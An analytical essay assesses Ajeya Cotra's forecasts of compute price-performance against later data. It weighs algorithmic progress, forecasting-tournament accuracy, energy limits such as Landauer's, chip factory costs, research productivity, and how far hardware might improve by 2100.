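Cotra's assumption of a 2.5-year doubling time has held up so far. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that it was "looking pretty good" after two years of new chips. He reached a similar verdict in 2026 from Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. The forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, but the forecast of algorithmic progress was far off, at 30% a year against an actual 200%.

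Over five years, the error in algorithmic efficiency is much larger than the error in hardware price-performance. Price-performance rises fourfold at Cotra's rate and 7.3-fold at the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, so the error is less than a factor of two even against the fastest current estimate. Algorithmic efficiency rises 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%, an error of a factor of 65.

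Cotra based her algorithmic forecast mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the 2012 model, AlexNet. The computation needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years because she expected faster progress on a narrow test that many researchers could optimise for directly than on a general task.

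Her adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements on it. There was more room for progress at the frontier. The superforecasters were asked about the same image test and also expected slow progress, with a halving time of 1.6 years.

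Nobody knows the true rate precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much faster decline in the computation needed to match a capability that another model already has. By that measure, efficiency rose 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, so the computation needed halved every two to three months. All of these estimates imply that Cotra's forecast was too slow, but they differ on how much.

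She also left out the increasing length of training runs, which adds computation without changing the price or number of chips. Alexander attributes 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective computation to the forecasts. Removing her 30% for algorithmic progress leaves growth of about 2.8-fold in computation itself, compared with 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's data. This error was smaller than the algorithmic one, but it also made her dates later.

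In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Alexander now considers the original date about twenty years too late, and Cotra's hardware forecast accounts for very little of that error. Moravec's price forecasts were also good, but his early forecasts of when AI would arrive were much worse, and were too soon rather than too late.

### Accuracy beyond ten years

Forecasting tournaments provide larger samples than these individual cases, but over much shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts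 was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat the trend rule.

This is encouraging for anyone who extrapolates, with two reservations. First, the simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Second, the forecasters expected too little progress in AI and too much in green technology. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50.

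The tournament gives no reason to trust accurate short-term forecasters more about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, so good short-term forecasters do not share a distinctive view of the long term. The next questions resolve in 2030, only eight years after the forecasts. For periods of ten years or more, the evidence on computing consists mainly of the hindcasts of up to about twenty years and scattered predictions like those of Bell, Moravec and the 1962 engineers.

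No forecast made with the fraction rule has reached its horizon, and Cotra's good record since 2020 does not yet test her ceiling.

The closest thing to an older test is Bell and Gray's safe figure for the fifty years after 1997, a 100,000-fold gain, or five orders of magnitude. By Nordhaus's rates, computing had gained about 9.7 orders of magnitude in the previous fifty years, so their figure was in effect half of past progress, though they did not calculate it that way and meant it as a minimum. With 21 years left, GPU price-performance has already gained about 4.8 orders of magnitude and will probably pass five soon. CPU price-performance has gained 3.2 and has almost stopped improving. Half of past progress therefore looks too low for GPUs and too high for CPUs, but hardly anyone in 1997 would have thought to ask which kind of chip the forecast covered.

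## What physics, cost and research effort say about the remaining improvement

Past prices can't show how much improvement is left, but we can estimate the obstacles to it by taking an inside view. Every calculation uses energy, chip factories keep getting more expensive, and each gain has taken more research than the one before. Energy gives the most reliable numbers to compare with Cotra's six orders of magnitude.

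### The energy a calculation needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

**kT ln 2**

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. A circuit that multiplies two numbers and keeps only the result, for example, has usually lost the information about which two numbers went in.

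Current chips are nowhere near this limit. NVIDIA's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of that gap engineers could close while keeping today's basic technology. (CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all processors.)

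Part of the gap has to remain because chips must be reliable. Random thermal motion would keep flipping a bit protected by only the Landauer energy, and reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times that energy. An operation also involves many transistors. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300, of which perhaps 30 switch in any one operation, and the control circuits around it can raise that to thousands.

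A chip also uses energy to charge the wires that carry its signals, and this energy rises with the wire's length and with the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage therefore saves a lot of energy, but transistors limit how low it can go. At room temperature, the voltage controlling a transistor has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. Theorists have put the lowest workable supply at 36 millivolts, but the current through an "on" transistor would then be only about four times the current through an "off" one. Ho and colleagues thought a practical chip would need between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

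They gave each of these quantities a range and simulated many combinations. The middle estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to compare it with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, because the work in a simple multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is 207 times the H100's efficiency, a possible gain of 2.3 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace chips would achieve the full 207-fold gain in about 21 years.

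The division by 16 is debatable because halving the number of bits has usually only doubled a chip's speed. If energy use fell only in proportion to the number of bits, the remaining gain would be about 800-fold, which is still within one standard deviation of the middle estimate.

### From joules to dollars

Computing could become much cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient, because electricity is still a small part of its cost. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, while running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, the total cost would fall only about 11-fold, because the electricity would still cost $3,000.

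Electricity therefore does eventually limit how much computation a dollar can buy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. At the estimated efficiency limit for conventional chips, that powers about 10²² 16-bit operations, a hundredth of Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. This would be a gain of 3.3 orders of magnitude over an H100 at its 2023 price, with 1.0 coming from chips becoming free and 2.3 from better efficiency. That is a little over a quarter of the twelve orders of magnitude computing has already gained.

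Electricity at 2 cents would add 0.7 orders of magnitude, and counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones would add another 1.2. Together they would bring the figure for conventional chips to 8.5 × 10²³, just short of the ceiling, but most of that gain comes from counting easier operations.

### Reversible and optical hardware

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around it is reversible computing, in which the machine can always reconstruct the inputs from the outputs. The circuits also have to be adiabatic, meaning they charge and discharge gradually and recover most of the energy instead of turning it into heat. Some of these ideas already save energy in ordinary chips.

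A fully reversible computer would remove the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, but designers would have to rework the chips substantially. It would also charge its circuits gradually, which makes them slower, so a buyer would need more chips to do the same work in the same time. That isn't worthwhile while chips account for 90% of the cost. It would make sense only once chips were very cheap, which is also when the energy limit would start to matter.

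Optical links could greatly reduce the energy used to move data, even if transistors still did the arithmetic, because light can carry a signal without charging the whole length of a wire. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5. The 207-fold estimate excludes both optical links and chips that compute inside their memory. Cotra was therefore right that there is some room for improvement beyond conventional silicon, though nobody has shown that any of these alternatives would be cheaper to make.

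### The price of a factory

Rock's law is that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Gordon Moore publicised it and credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. According to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), an advanced factory now costs more than $10 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, typically puts 30–50% of its revenue into capital spending.

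A commenter under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, who works in the industry, used rising factory costs to argue against long extrapolations. A TSMC factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. If factory costs double every 4 years and the economy doubles every 25, then by about 2080 a single factory will cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. The industry would have to slow down long before that. For factory costs to remain a constant share of the economy, their growth would have to slow about sixfold. If the fall in computing prices depends on that growth, a 3.5-year doubling time for computing per dollar would lengthen to more than 20 years.

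The date is sensitive to the growth rate. The commenter also cited an estimate that costs rose 13% a year between 2001 and 2014, doubling every 5.5 years, which would move the crossover to about 2107. A more realistic limit is a factory costing 1% of world GDP, which would happen by about 2047 at the faster rate and 2060 at the slower one.

Rising factory costs do not make computing more expensive if output rises faster, and each factory produces far more than its predecessors did. Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, describes how the cost of making a chip stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of transistors on it repeatedly doubled, halving the cost of each transistor every time. Companies could also build smaller factories when large ones become too expensive.

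The commenter answered that smaller factories are much less efficient. The most advanced machines for printing circuits cost about €150 million each in 2021. They make light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser strong enough to turn them into plasma. A weaker laser would produce no usable light, so it couldn't be used to build a cheaper, slower machine. Stacking transistors in layers doesn't avoid the problem either, because each layer needs its own manufacturing steps. The cost therefore rises with the number of layers, and every extra step could ruin the chip.

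Recent prices support the pessimists about manufacturing. In October 2025 Hutcheson, long a champion of Moore's law, declared it dead in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* because the cost per square centimetre of wafer was rising faster than the number of transistors on it. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims relays a press report that wafers made with TSMC's newest process would cost about 66% more than those of the previous generation. If the new process fits 10–20% more transistors into the same area, each transistor would cost around 40–50% more.

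But manufacturing has contributed little to the recent gains in AI chips, as Dally's figures showed. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) expects further improvement to come from design, materials and ways of integrating chips. Rock's law is therefore a good reason to expect less from shrinking transistors, but a weaker reason to expect computing prices to stop falling.

Spending on AI faces a similar limit and will probably reach it sooner. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies keep spending more. On that trend, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the post considers unlikely unless AI becomes far more capable first. Once spending levels off, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold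 a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth projected for 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the post assumes price-performance keeps improving at its old rate. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If sales stop growing, research budgets probably will too, and hardware progress has so far depended on growing budgets.

### How much research each gain takes

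*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the pace of Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Progress stayed steady only because the industry's research effort grew at about the same rate.

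This suggests another way to arrive at a fraction. Suppose that every doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research anyone has ever done on chips, produces the same number of doublings in price-performance. Then

**fraction = future doublings of cumulative research / past doublings of cumulative research.**

If research effort doubles half as many times in the future as it did in the past, price-performance will improve by half as many orders of magnitude as it already has. Research effort growing at 6.8% a year doubles about every ten years, or 5.9 times in sixty years. If those doublings improved price-performance by twelve orders of magnitude, each one doubled it about 6.8 times.

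The number of future doublings depends on how fast research grows. The table starts from 2025. If research had grown 6.8% a year until then, the accumulated stock would equal about 15 years of research at the current level. The last column uses a lower return of five doublings of price-performance per doubling of research, which matches recent figures in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Yearly growth in research after 2025 | Doublings of cumulative research by 2100 | Fraction | Orders of magnitude | Orders of magnitude at the lower return |
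|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 7.4 | 1.25 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| 3% | 4.3 | 0.74 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 3.1 | 0.53 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| None | 2.6 | 0.44 | 5.3 | 3.9 |

The 1% row is probably the best guess if people do all the research. If research budgets grow with the economy at 3% a year and researchers' wages grow at 2%, companies can hire only 1% more researchers each year. This gives a fraction of 0.53, very close to Cotra's guess. This calculation is the best argument for one half so far, because it starts from something economists have measured.

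The argument is still fragile. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 18 is for transistor density, not price-performance. The calculation also assumes a constant return on research and includes no physical limit. Using the lower return reduces the fraction in the 1% row from 0.53 to 0.39.

The table shows that progress would continue even if research budgets stayed constant. The first doubling of the cumulative total would take about 15 years instead of ten, the second 29, and the third 59. At the historical return, price-performance would double every 2.2 years at first, then every 4.3 years, then every 8.7. The end of the AI investment boom would therefore slow hardware progress gradually over several decades.

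### AI that does chip research

The calculation changes if AI can do the research, because the number of researchers then no longer depends on how many people companies can hire. Davidson built this into his 2023 model of how quickly AI will advance. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the model simulates hardware research, software research and spending on training together. More capable AI automates more research tasks, which makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing allows companies to train more capable AI.

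Davidson estimates how fast investment in hardware research will grow and what it will yield, rather than assuming that a particular fraction of past progress will recur. Recently, price-performance had grown at about 25% a year while investment grew at about 5%. He expected investment to grow at about 17% a year once governments and large companies recognised the economic value of advanced AI. Price-performance growth would then rise to as much as 88% a year, doubling price-performance in under ten months, though it would take many years to speed up that much. He called the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

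Automating research with AI can raise the fraction substantially. If AI does 20% of the tasks in a field and people move to the other 80%, each remaining task gets 25% more workers. Automating half of the tasks doubles the effective research effort, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. If research grows 1% a year and AI multiplies it tenfold from 2040, cumulative research would double 6.1 times by 2100 instead of 3.1, which would raise the fraction from 0.53 to about 1.03.

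That calculation treats chip research as if it were all thinking, but much of it requires building test chips, adjusting machines and waiting for results. A new factory also takes years to build. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves out hardware research, which it says has longer lead times than software research. One of the forecasters nevertheless thinks a year might be enough for automated hardware work to make a substantial difference.

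AI already contributes to chip design on a small scale. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve code, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip. This shows that AI can improve circuits that experts have already optimised, but not that chips are improving any faster as a result. Simplifying one circuit is also far less than doing 90% of the tasks in chip research.

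### A pessimistic estimate and an optimistic one

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives one of the most detailed pessimistic forecasts. It predicts that FLOP/s per dollar will improve 10- to 100-fold in about fifteen years. Ted Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics and spent years studying possible successors to the transistor, including optical and reversible computing.

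They based this on what had changed between NVIDIA's A100 and the H100 three years later:

| Source of the gain | Increase | What they expected next |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors in the same area | 50% | A slowdown |
| Higher clock speed | 40% | A marked slowdown |
| More operations per transistor in each clock cycle | 50% | Probably a slowdown, but with much more uncertainty |

Speed rose about 3.2-fold, but the price rose too, so performance per dollar only about doubled. The price of each transistor went up slightly. TSMC's plans showed density gains slowing further, to 30% and then at least 10% for its next two processes, from 74–88% for earlier ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw the most room for improvement in chip design. But they noted that Google's AI chip was almost exactly as efficient as NVIDIA's, which might mean designers were running out of ideas.

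They were even more pessimistic about energy. If chips became 100 times cheaper, electricity would be the main cost, and they gave less than a 1% chance that transistors would become 100,000 times more efficient within twenty years. Laboratories working on replacements for the transistor were struggling to achieve even a twofold gain. Cheap fusion power would not solve the problem, because transmission lines and cabling would still cost money.

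The paper's hardware forecast is less pessimistic than its title suggests. Continuing the trend it measured gives a 38-fold gain over fifteen years, while Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time gives 64-fold. The paper disagrees with Cotra mostly about how much computation human-level AI would need. Its energy arguments are strong evidence against a gain of five orders of magnitude in twenty years, but much weaker evidence against six in eighty. Progress since 2023 has also been faster than the low end of the paper's range.

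*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) is much more optimistic. It asks how far AI could improve hardware if human constraints did not matter. It accepts the estimate of about 200-fold improvement for conventional chips, then calculates how close a new technology could get to Landauer's limit.

The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it has to erase about eight bits. Rounding this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips are estimated at about 10¹³, which leaves roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, and reversible computing might go further.

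This estimate comes from a self-described rough research note and is best read as an upper bound. Reaching it would require erasing each bit with only the theoretical minimum energy, although reliable storage alone probably takes 10 to 100 times more. It would also require a multiplier that erases only ten bits, whereas Ho and colleagues assumed at least 30 transistor switches for a simpler 4-bit operation. Allowing a factor of 30 for reliability cuts the gain to about five orders of magnitude. The estimate is per joule, so it doesn't address whether anyone could make such hardware cheaply.

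### How far to move the fraction

The table converts both energy limits into dollars so they can be compared with the fraction. It assumes that chips cost nothing and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it measures the gain relative to an H100 at its 2023 price.

| Energy efficiency reached | Gain per dollar, orders of magnitude | Share of the past twelve |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1.0 | 0.09 |
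| Limit for conventional chips | 3.3 | 0.28 |
| Landauer's limit, ten erased bits per operation | 8.0 | 0.67 |

These limits are most useful for ruling out high fractions. Repeating three quarters of past progress would require practical reversible computing or much cheaper electricity. Repeating all of it would require computing to improve on the last row by a factor of about 10,000. The research calculation can produce fractions above one only because it leaves out physical limits.

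The lower estimate, a quarter of past progress or 3.3 orders of magnitude, looks achievable without any new kind of hardware, but only if chips become almost free. It is also about one order of magnitude more than the 144-fold gain that Cotra could itemise. Reaching six orders of magnitude would take a further factor of about 500, from some combination of cheaper electricity, optical links, lower precision and technologies that don't exist yet. That is possible in 75 years, but it shouldn't be the default assumption if humans do all the research.

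On that assumption, the inside view supports lowering the middle estimate from six orders of magnitude to four or five, a fraction of about 0.4. If AI takes over most chip research before mid-century, the original fraction of one half becomes reasonable again, and most of the gain would probably arrive decades before 2100. Either adjustment is smaller than the uncertainty in the research calculation, where two plausible values for the returns on research give 4.7 and 6.3 orders of magnitude for the same growth in effort.
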